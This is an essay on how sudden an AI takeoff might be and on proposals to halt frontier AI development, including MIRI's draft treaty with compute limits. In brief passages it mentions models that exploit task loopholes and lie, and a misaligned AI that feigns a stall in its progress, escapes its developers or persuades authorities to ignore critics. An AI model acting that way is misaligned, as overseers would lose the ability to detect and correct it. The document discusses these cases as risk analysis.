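# Sudden or gradual AI takeoff, and when to halt AI development

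## What an early halt and a superintelligence ban would each stop

AI takeoff is the transition from AI with roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. People who expect a takeoff disagree about how long it would last, whether progress would be smooth or come in jumps, and whether to let it start. Some want to halt development of the most capable AI systems now. Others would ban only superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, or would wait for clearer signs of danger before halting anything.

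The disagreements over how sudden AI takeoff will be and when to halt development seem connected, because anyone who expects a sudden jump has little reason to count on a warning first. It is harder to tell how closely they are connected, partly because people use "ban", "pause" and "halt" for quite different proposals.

Developers build a modern AI system as a neural network with hundreds of billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Rather than writing the system's behaviour by hand, they use an automated process called training, which tunes the weights until the network does well on its training tasks. Frontier training produces the most capable models of the day. Researchers measure its scale by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations) used to train a model. The largest runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025,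 according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of that report. Better algorithms and data also make models more capable, so the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling.

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue goals compatible with what people want. Developers can't write a goal directly into a network's weights, and current models sometimes exploit loopholes in their tasks or lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent it. People can correct a weak system when it misbehaves, but most calls for a halt are motivated by the fear of a misaligned system too capable for people to correct.

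The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has worked on this problem since long before chatbots. It started with technical alignment research and began turning towards policy and public communication in mid-2023. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI says its research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

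### The early halt in MIRI's draft agreement

An early halt means stopping the growth of frontier AI capability now, well below superintelligence. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted a treaty for such a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which other countries would join over time. The treaty's central provisions limit training compute.

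| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with code and data; approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site; only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Ban |

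Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at full speed. They would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. The draft would require owners of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to keep it in a declared facility open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find and register those clusters. Someone with a cluster of 16 or fewer could still break the training limit, but would have to run it undetected for at least two years.

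The proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP is low by industry standards. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly available models of 2025, took about four and five times as much compute, respectively. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, and the largest runs that year used around a hundred times the proposed limit. Existing laws also set higher thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" from 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model from 10^26. Those laws impose duties on developers who pass the thresholds, while MIRI's draft would forbid training above its limit.

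The draft would therefore prevent any company using the methods of 2025 from training even a replacement for its best model, let alone a more capable successor. People could keep using the models they already have. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and no government could recall the many whose weights developers had released.

A fixed compute limit alone would permit more capable models every year, because past trends suggest that the operations needed to reach a given ability fall about threefold annually. Scher and colleagues worry still more about single inventions. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another advance like it might come with little warning. The draft would therefore also restrict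 research, which is its most controversial part. The restriction would cover training methods that greatly raise general capability or reduce the resources needed to achieve it, as well as more efficient AI chips and techniques for spreading training across scattered machines. Work on narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

MIRI's team explains in a post about the limits that they cover even models MIRI does not consider dangerous in the relevant sense because nobody knows how much training compute a superintelligence, or an automated AI researcher, would need. The best-known forecasting tool, the "scaling laws", relates compute to a model's error in predicting text. It does not directly predict what the model will be able to do, and it assumes that algorithms and data stay the same. The team would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers learn what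 a model can do only after training it, and by then it may be too late. The team compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the driver should brake hard.

Uncertainty about how close AI is to becoming catastrophically dangerous is not enough to justify an early halt. The case for one also depends on a halt doing far less harm than the catastrophe, and on slower development not revealing the danger in time to stop. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan has real drawbacks, including lost benefits from better AI, the loss of the American lead and some danger that governments would abuse the monitoring. They judge these worth accepting to avoid even a 10% chance of human extinction. A reader who thought the chance was far lower, or who expected to see the danger in time, could agree that nobody knows how close it is and still favor continuing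 development.

Even a cautious limit of 10^24 FLOP may be too high. MIRI's team calls the limit a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence below it with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins. The team also expected adoption to take one or two years. If training efficiency tripled each year, a run at the limit would by then match one that needed 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the old efficiency, and the team thought efficiency had recently been improving much faster. One commenter on the post thought that 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on a single H100, might be enough for superintelligence, which would make enforcement impractical.

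Scher and colleagues' draft aims to stop capability from growing before AI systems can automate AI research, which is a more definite goal than avoiding a danger point whose location is unknown. Past that point, they argue, AI systems might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Enforcement would also get harder, because an automated researcher could find algorithms efficient enough to make up for the limits on chips. Governments would then have to control the running of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would require far more intrusive inspection. Delaying a halt also lets AI chips spread and gives states time to build secret facilities.

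MIRI's team intends the halt to be temporary. The conditions it suggests for lifting the halt include an alignment field with a years-long record of success, expert agreement that methods for aligning superintelligence work, and a single cautious project under global monitoring. The team thinks meeting these conditions could take decades.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

A much larger group has signed a much shorter statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, launched it on 22 October 2025. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, signed it alongside the political strategist Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

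The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would stay in place until most scientists agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The only other text is a paragraph of context.

The call for a superintelligence ban contains no compute limit, no test for what counts as superintelligence and no rule about training below that level. It also names no one to judge whether scientists agree or the public consents. The organisers presented this as a virtue. In the press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) contrasts the initiative with slowing AI development and promotes controllable tools for health, energy and education. Stuart Russell, a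 computer scientist who signed, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and compared it to an ordinary demand for adequate safety measures.

Suppose a company plans to train a model with ten times the compute of its last frontier model. MIRI's draft would forbid the run. The statement would forbid it only if the result would be a superintelligence, which the company may not know until the run is over. Anyone enforcing the ban would therefore need a margin of safety below the forbidden level. A wide margin would make the ban close to an early halt, while a narrow one would let frontier training continue for now. People who disagree about how wide the margin should be can still sincerely sign the statement.

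Like the signatories, MIRI wants to prohibit superintelligence. Article I of its draft forbids all parties to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to permit activities that "materially advance" towards it, because nobody can say when further progress would produce it. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues cite the statement and offer their agreement as an example of what such a prohibition "could look like in practice". MIRI therefore sees the early halt as the way to carry out the ban, and the dispute is over where to draw the line and when it should take effect.

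### Positions in between

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would permanently outlaw superintelligence and also pause the development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department has safety rules in place (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill is unlikely to pass.

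Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This includes AI that only matches human performance, which is well short of what MIRI or the Future of Life Institute means by the word. On a strict reading, the permanent ban could stop development at about the point where takeoff begins.

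A British bill from the same month defines the systems it targets by their effects instead. Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it for the campaign group ControlAI, though bills of its type rarely become law. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, it covers systems that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or evading the relevant human authorities. It would also "monitor and restrict the precursors" of superintelligence, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* page. How much frontier training that would stop depends on what counts as a precursor.

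Another option is to build the ability to halt before deciding whether to use it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call this ability an "Off Switch". It consists of the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for monitoring AI development worldwide and stopping it on demand. In their preferred future, "Off Switch and Halt", governments build this infrastructure and later use it to impose a moratorium that might last decades. They find the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in the three alternatives they consider: a US national race to superintelligence, light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. The off switch has a political advantage because people who see no need for a halt today can still want the ability to order one.

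It does not specify what would trigger the off switch. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the paper describes one route in which an AI disaster serves as a "warning shot" and persuades governments to agree on a short pause, during which they prepare a longer moratorium. It also cautions that no such warning may come before the catastrophe itself, so governments might choose to halt without one. MIRI recommends a global halt, starting with the off switch if a halt is not yet politically feasible. In a 2026 appeal that Clark reported in a newsletter, AI company employees also put building the ability first, asking for tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

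A conditional halt is a promise to stop if specified danger signs appear. The sign might be a test result, such as a model that can do the work of an AI research team, or an event, such as a model escaping its developer's control. A company can make such a promise about its own models, or governments can make one together. This approach lets society benefit from better AI until there is evidence of danger, and nobody has to guess at a compute limit years ahead. But it works only if the sign appears, people recognise it, and they are then able to stop. A company's promise also binds only that company, leaving its competitors free to continue. An off switch would make it possible to stop everyone, but it would not make the sign appear any sooner.

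Some supporters of a superintelligence ban reject this kind of waiting as firmly as MIRI does. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". A person can therefore want the ban immediately and still allow today's frontier training to continue. Someone else can accept that frontier training will eventually have to stop but think that point is some way off.

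Both depend on having enough time. No one knows how long the warning interval would be between a danger sign clear enough to act on and the moment when stopping AI no longer prevents a catastrophe. Governments would also need time to agree on a halt and make it effective. MIRI expects that building an off switch could take years, and its draft treaty allows four months after taking effect just to find and register the chips. A discontinuity, a jump in AI capability far above the earlier trend, might leave almost no warning interval. A gradual takeoff might leave a long one, though gradual progress can also be quick, and people can watch a danger grow without agreeing that it is one. Most of the disagreement between supporters of an early halt and supporters of milder alternatives is about whether there would still be time to act if people waited.

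## What "discontinuous takeoff" can mean

A discontinuous takeoff sounds like one that would leave no time to act. But people use the phrase for at least four different claims:

- Some measure of AI progress will jump far above its earlier trend.
- Takeoff will be short in calendar time.
- Smooth progress will cross a threshold beyond which its practical effects are much larger.
- Lessons and safety methods from weaker AI will stop working on stronger AI.

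Someone can believe any one of these and reject the rest.

### How the claims come apart

One measure of a technology can jump without much else changing. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies meant to inform forecasts about AI, found that when the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, it raised the record for the tallest structure by about 10,000 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. The practical consequences were small. Similarly, a new training method might bring twenty years' worth of progress on one AI test in a month, but getting from human-level AI to superintelligence might still take decades of ordinary work.

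Takeoff can also be short without any jump. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts how the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs only by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. A two-day takeoff would be fast even if each hour's AI were only slightly better than the last. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only a little higher than the point beside it but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely.

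Alexander illustrated threshold effects in an earlier post, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). In his example, an AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, and researchers can measure it only vaguely. Someone publishes a minor paper about improvement on a benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and the AI transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. The rate of progress never changes, but almost all of the visible effect comes in the year the AI passes through the human range. Alexander was explaining the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who accepts that progress may look gradual afterwards to someone who knows what to plot, but doubts that it will look gradual at the time on the measures people care about.

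A milder threshold effect has already appeared in language models. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to reason in steps before it answers. This method beats direct answers only in models above a certain scale, but the overall performance of models using it improves smoothly as they grow.

The claim about safety methods is that methods tested on weak AI systems would fail on strong ones. This would follow from a view that the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit describes in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022). The view sorts AI into sharp categories, with systems too weak to deceive people competently on one side and systems whose deception nobody could notice on the other.

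That failure doesn't require a jump in ability. A commenter on Kulveit's post asked readers to imagine that yesterday's AI was not quite able to kill everyone and today's is barely able to. The two would be almost equally capable, but developers would only have seen how the AI behaves when it has no chance of succeeding. Conversely, a model could jump far ahead of its predecessor in mathematics and still respond to the same safety training.

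People sometimes use "takeoff" to imply more, such as one group ending up with far more powerful AI than anyone else. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats this as a separate feature in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Such a lead could follow a smooth takeoff as well as a sudden one.

### Christiano's definition, by world output

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the most widely used definition in 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. World output now grows roughly 3% a year, so it doubles in about 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

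By this standard, almost everything in economic history has been slow. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for times when output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one apparent case between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify, so a "slow" AI takeoff could still be a huge upheaval.

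Christiano's definition depends on how output accelerates, so smooth growth can count as either a slow or a fast takeoff. Suppose AI work is a perfect substitute for human work, human output grows 3% a year, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces about as much as people do. Total output slightly more than doubles in the four years before that, so takeoff is slow. If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces about half as much as people do. Total output grows by only about two-thirds in the four years before that, so takeoff is fast.

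Economic output can also lag behind AI's capabilities. Yudkowsky has seriously suggested that AI might destroy the world before regulators let the average person buy a self-driving car.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked on AI Impacts' historical check, has a more basic objection. He argues that the important date is the point of no return, after which stopping AI would no longer prevent a catastrophe, and that it could come years before economic output accelerates. Speeding up the whole economy takes new factories and products, as well as AI cheap enough to replace many workers. But a single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to control a political faction. A misaligned AI might need even less, since it could win by persuading the authorities to keep ignoring the people who want to stop it.

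Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not really pick up until around 1850. A critic pointed out that Britain's population had more than doubled between 1500 and 1700, which was very fast for the time, and Kokotajlo accepted that the case gave less support than he had thought. Christiano still expects output to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because companies could put AI products to use much faster than earlier technologies. Kokotajlo does not claim to know that the point of no return will come first, but if it could, a government that waited for a four-year doubling of output as its danger sign might wait too long.

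### AI Impacts' definition, by years of progress

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what people would have expected by extending the past trend. It measures the size in years of progress at the old rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls anything from 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large.

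Unlike Christiano's definition, this one identifies jumps, but the result depends on what people measure and how they draw the trend. The Eiffel Tower's 10,000-year jump shrinks to 54 years if the measure is the tallest freestanding structure still standing at the time. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy ships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, whose growth rate itself rises over time. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says that the researchers use judgment to choose the trend.

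They also exclude measures that start from zero. By such a measure, the first scooter of a new brand would count as infinitely many years of progress in the number of those scooters, even though it is unimportant. The exclusion makes sense for scooters, but it could hide an important first in AI if no broader measure had been tracking the same ability. A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would not strictly count as a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. The researchers acknowledge that a fast enough loop would look much like a discontinuity to the people living through it.

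### Davidson's definition, by share of tasks

In a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined takeoff by the share of cognitive tasks AI could automate, rather than by output or trend lines. Takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of these tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone doing those tasks.

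This separates what AI could do from what slow-moving businesses have done with it. The 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary, as Davidson says. A starting point of 5% might reflect a single success such as automated driving, while by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. The share is also hard to measure, and the 2020 weights leave out the new kinds of work that keep appearing.

Davidson measures takeoff up to roughly human-level AI, while Bostrom measures it from that point on, so two people can give very different "takeoff times" without disagreeing. Davidson chose the earlier period because he thinks more of the disagreement about speed concerns it. He also believes that AI able to do every cognitive task could very likely disempower humanity if it wanted to, so the point of no return may come before the end of the period he measures, though his measure can't show when. His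 framework forecasts a takeoff of about three years, but it doesn't predict when AI will become superhuman at deception or understand its own situation. A three-year takeoff could also involve either steady progress or one leap at the end.

### A task with 100 steps

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed with probability 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. At 99% per step, the probability is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% makes success nearly 14,000 times as likely.

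Here is what happens if the error rate simply halves every year:

| Year | Error rate per step | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.00000002% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 8% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 28% |
| 5 | 0.625% | 53% |
| 6 | 0.3125% | 73% |

By AI Impacts' definition, the error rate has no discontinuity, because it stays on its trend throughout. Whether the chance of finishing has one depends on which trend a researcher extends. If the researcher extends a straight line from each year's gain to predict the next, the result in year 2 arrives about 220 years early. That counts as a large discontinuity, though the AI still fails more than 99 times in 100. Between years 3 and 5, when the AI goes from rarely finishing to finishing more often than not, no result is even two years early. If the researcher extends an exponential trend in the same way,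 every result from year 2 onwards is lower than predicted.

We can apply Davidson's definition only if we know how long other tasks are. If every cognitive task had 100 steps and employers required an even chance of success, AI would go from doing none of them to doing all of them between years 4 and 5. If tasks ranged from 10 steps to 10,000, AI would take about ten years to go from the shortest to the longest, because the length it can manage doubles each year. To apply Christiano's definition, we would also need to know, among other things, how much of world output depends on such tasks and how quickly companies hand them over to AI.

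The example is a threshold effect under any of these definitions, and it could matter for safety. A developer might consider a model safe because escaping would take 100 correct steps. A few years of smooth progress would remove that protection, even if the model's goals stayed the same. Real AI systems can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so the actual numbers would differ.

### The trouble with "slow" and "continuous"

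Christiano's "slow" takeoff can reach superintelligence sooner than a "fast" one. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is somewhat likely, because developers in a slow takeoff use AI to improve AI from early on, rather than only near the end as in a fast one. Raemon worries that policymakers will hear "slow" and assume they have plenty of time, and proposes replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard".

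Yudkowsky has resisted Christiano's related claim that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world sooner. The claim is true if slow and fast takeoff reach superintelligence on the same date. But people who expect a slow takeoff have often expected superintelligence later, in which case the large impacts may come later too.

The word "continuous" can also mislead. In mathematics, a continuous curve can rise almost vertically, and a staircase is discontinuous even if its steps are regular enough to predict. Matthew Barnett, in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), defines continuous takeoff as development roughly in line with what people would have expected from past progress. He reports that some readers preferred "gradual" or "incremental". He also notes that someone extending the trend of the 1700s would have badly underestimated the 1800s, so whether development is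 in line with past progress depends on which period a forecaster uses.

Whether progress looks discontinuous also depends on the horizontal axis. Kulveit points out that the jump made by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, looks much smaller when plotted against the effort spent on learning instead of the date. It seems clearest to call a takeoff fast only if it takes little calendar time, and to use "discontinuity" only for a jump above a stated trend in a stated measure.

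### Which claims matter for warning, and which for alignment

Calendar time most directly affects how much warning people get, however smooth the curve is. One commenter asked Kulveit what difference continuity would make if an AI went from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit answered that a developer with good automatic oversight could still stop the training partway, which would be impossible with a true jump. Another commenter replied that a misaligned AI might pretend to have stopped improving. Kulveit's answer seems right in principle, but it helps only developers who have built that oversight beforehand and can trust its results.

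Threshold effects can also reduce warning, because an AI may improve for years without doing anything alarming. In the 100-step example, someone tracking the error rate would have known years ahead roughly when the AI would start to succeed, while someone waiting for it to finish the task regularly would have had much less notice. A jump above trend removes the advantage of tracking progress this way, but only if it occurs in an ability that matters for danger.

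Whether lessons from weaker AI carry over to stronger AI is mainly a question about alignment. If they do, Kulveit argues, systems of intermediate strength give people more than one try at getting alignment right, and might help to align their successors. Kulveit adds that continuity does not solve alignment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that even without a sudden jump, safety methods fall further behind if AI's capabilities grow faster than people's ability to control them, although the gap may still be small.

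A long warning is much less useful if lessons from weaker AI do not carry over to superintelligence. A government that foresaw superintelligence thirty years ahead would have ample time to order a halt, but it could not use experiments on weaker AI to determine when it was safe to lift the halt.

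## Arguments over whether a jump is likely

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how suddenly AI would take off. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades and no single moment when everything changed. Yudkowsky thought humanlike AI would become superintelligent through more computing power and its own work, within a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting.

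Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. Yudkowsky says GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, refuted Hanson's view that AI abilities would stay specific to particular fields. He says his own prediction was wrong too, because events went even further from Hanson's view than he had expected. But a general system can still improve gradually, so this evidence doesn't settle whether there will be a jump.

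In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Christiano made a case for gradual progress that doesn't depend on Hanson's assumptions. Yudkowsky wrote a scathing commentary on it in September 2021, and the two then argued in an online chat. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) contains both the commentary and the chat.

### Humans and chimpanzees

A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's and has much the same structure. The two lineages split about seven million years ago, which is recent compared with the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. Yet humans have built spaceships, while chimpanzees have made no progress towards building one.

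Yudkowsky infers that a small change to a chimp-like brain must be enough to produce very general intelligence. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, yet the brains it shaped for making handaxes and outwitting rivals turned out to be able to build nuclear reactors. If AI has a similar threshold, developers might spend years making useful but limited systems before a modest improvement produces one that can learn almost anything.

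In Alexander's rough conversion, if 500 million years of evolution correspond to AI research since 1955, the seven million years from chimp to human correspond to about one year. A chimp-level AI could not double world output, so an AI that went from chimp to human level in a year would count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. Alexander calls the comparison very forced, and there is no particular reason for the two histories to run at proportional speeds.

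Christiano replies that evolution hardly selected chimpanzees for skill at technology, science or accumulating culture, because their survival hardly depended on it. Simple changes that would have made chimps much better at these things could therefore go unused for millions of years. Evolution doesn't select traits for their benefit to distant descendants, and it acts mostly on individuals, who gain less from shared knowledge than the group does. AI developers, however, want useful systems at every stage, so if a simple change would make their systems far more useful, someone should make it early. Alexander compares chimps to a company that designs brilliant products but has no sales department. Its sales would leap when it opened one, but companies that care about profit rarely leave such a gap.

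Christiano also argues that the chimp case is only limited evidence for a threshold, even if his explanation of it is uncertain. Suppose someone who had never heard of apes gave a 50% chance that evolution would neglect technology in this way, and so produce a jump even if intelligence has no threshold. The jump would then be at least half as likely without a threshold as with one, so learning about it could at most double the odds of a threshold. A person who started at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) should end no higher than 33% (odds of 1 to 2). But if Christiano's explanation deserved only a 10% chance beforehand, the odds could rise tenfold, and the same person could reach 71%. Yudkowsky thinks theories that explain away an awkward case often deserve a low probability.

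Yudkowsky mainly answers that Christiano has shown only that AI might develop differently from brains. He argues that general intelligence may have come late because evolution didn't select for technological ability, but a small change was still enough to produce it. He grants that current training methods are unlike evolution. Systems trained this way learn shallow patterns from enormous datasets, which made those of 2021 better than chimps at many tasks but less deeply intelligent. He sees no reason why such systems must pass through a stage with most of a human's generality and a tenth of the impact.

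In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo examines both halves of Christiano's reply. He gives a 45% chance that other animals lack advanced culture mainly because evolution didn't select for it, the explanation that best fits Christiano's view. He gives a 15% chance that the main reason is that culture is too complex for them, and a 40% chance that it is that culture isn't very useful until a species' other skills pass a threshold. For example, if learners copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, it lasts for about 10 rounds of copying on average, and at 95% it lasts for about 20. Small improvements in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more valuable, and AI might benefit from a similar effect even if its developers had been trying hard to improve it all along.

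Ngo is more doubtful that developers will notice what evolution missed. He puts 30% confidence in the claim that they will continually pursue every simple and powerful change. AI researchers, for example, dismissed the potential of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of early ones. Developers also don't design most of a network's abilities directly. They choose training tasks, often those easiest to measure, and hope the resulting skills carry over to other work. They could therefore miss a valuable ability for much the same reason evolution did. A reply to Ngo, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, takes it as obvious that simple changes to chimps would have helped, since humans did evolve, and says the real question is whether people would fail to find equivalent changes to AI.

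MIRI uses Christiano's premise to argue instead that AI could go far beyond humans. It points out that evolution did not optimise human brains for science, that people are bad at mental arithmetic, and that the width of the birth canal limited brain growth. MIRI's conclusion seems right, but it doesn't mean that AI will get there in one jump.

Neither Ngo nor Alexander thinks the chimp comparison settles much. Ngo finds Christiano's reply plausible but far from fully convincing, and Alexander thinks the comparison deserves little weight. It is good evidence that a small change can produce general intelligence, but much weaker evidence that thousands of well-paid people looking for such a change would find nothing useful on the way to it.

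### The missing piece

A similar argument about AI itself is that current systems may have most of the parts of general intelligence but lack one that would make the others work together. The missing part might be long-term memory. An AI that forgets each project once the project is finished can't learn a job the way a new employee does, however well it reasons. If someone found a way to give it a good memory, it might quickly get better at planning, research and correcting its own mistakes.

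Yudkowsky gives the example of reflection. In his sketch, chimps already have perception, concepts, memory of events and practical skills, and adding reflection produces a human. A developer who found the equivalent for AI could then make the working brain 100 times larger by using 100 times as many chips, which evolution couldn't do. Some of the AI's thoughts might also run 10,000 times as fast.

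Adding a missing part would cause a jump only if the other parts are worth much less without it and a poor version of it doesn't help much. Christiano doubts the second condition in particular. New technologies usually start out worse than the ones they replace, as early cars and digital computers did, and in important fields people invest in them well before they catch up. For example, the first long-term memory for AI might be expensive and often recall the wrong thing, but it would still be useful for some jobs, and companies would improve it.

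People can also make up for an ability that an AI lacks. Ngo notes that an AI can be valuable without being good at every part of a job, because humans can do the rest, whereas an animal in the wild has to do everything for itself. Someone using a forgetful AI can keep notes and give them to it at the start of each session. Much of the economic value would then arrive before the invention that gives AI the missing ability, so the invention would add less. This helps less if the danger comes from an AI working without people, because nobody would make up for the missing ability before the AI gained it.

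A related argument for a jump is that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm. Researchers at AI Impacts reply that people have invented many simple things, but large jumps have been rare. They would take the argument more seriously if there were strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple, and if simple inventions turned out to cause jumps more often than their research suggested.

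Yudkowsky thinks AI has already had inventions of this kind. He cites the transformer and AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 did far better than specialists expected, even after its predecessor had surprised them. Its ingredients may all have had precedents, but in Yudkowsky's view only DeepMind knew how to combine them. He also mentions AI systems that don't work at all until someone adds a particular training technique.

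Christiano agrees that this happens all the time to individual projects. He doesn't expect it to happen to the best system in a field, whose developers have already found the easy improvements. He thought transformers helped significantly but were not a huge jump compared with making models bigger. This fits the estimate in MIRI's draft agreement that the transformer was worth about two years of ordinary progress. AI Impacts requires ten years for a discontinuity, so the transformer falls well short. But a two-year gain in one step could still use up most of a short warning interval.

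I think the best reason to worry about a missing piece is that the same insight might have a larger effect if it came later. Ngo distinguishes insights that substitute for computing power from insights that make better use of it. If insights mainly substitute for computing power, its steady growth smooths out the irregular arrival of ideas. If they mainly make better use of it, a late idea can have a much larger effect at once, because the hardware is already there. Ngo thought AI had probably moved from the first situation towards the second, though he was very uncertain.

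Such a delay would require everyone to overlook a valuable idea for years despite strong reasons to look for it. A commenter suggested looking for new algorithms that had suddenly made typical problems in their field about 100 times faster to solve. Christiano knew of none with a significant economic effect. He said that even one would make him somewhat more sympathetic to fast takeoff, and that he would probably change his mind a lot if they were common.

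### A worse version comes first

Christiano argues that a jump is unlikely because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and a slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would affect the world almost as much. If many capable groups are competing, one of them should build the worse version first.

Christiano also argues that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train an AI that would merely transform the world, and earned enormous profits in the meantime. Similarly, if an AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, he would expect that a system built years earlier could have done so in a month.

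If he is right, superintelligence will arrive in a world that AI has already changed. A commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* similarly argued that wildly superhuman systems will appear under crucially different conditions if AI systems roughly as good as people at software engineering, computer security and other remote work exist for several years first.

Christiano's argument that a jump is unlikely depends on heavy competition. He attributes AlphaGo's rapid progress partly to the fact that individual programmers had set the standard in computer Go until a large laboratory took it up. By the time AI is close to transforming the world, he expects trillions of dollars of investment, which would leave few easy leaps. He says he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

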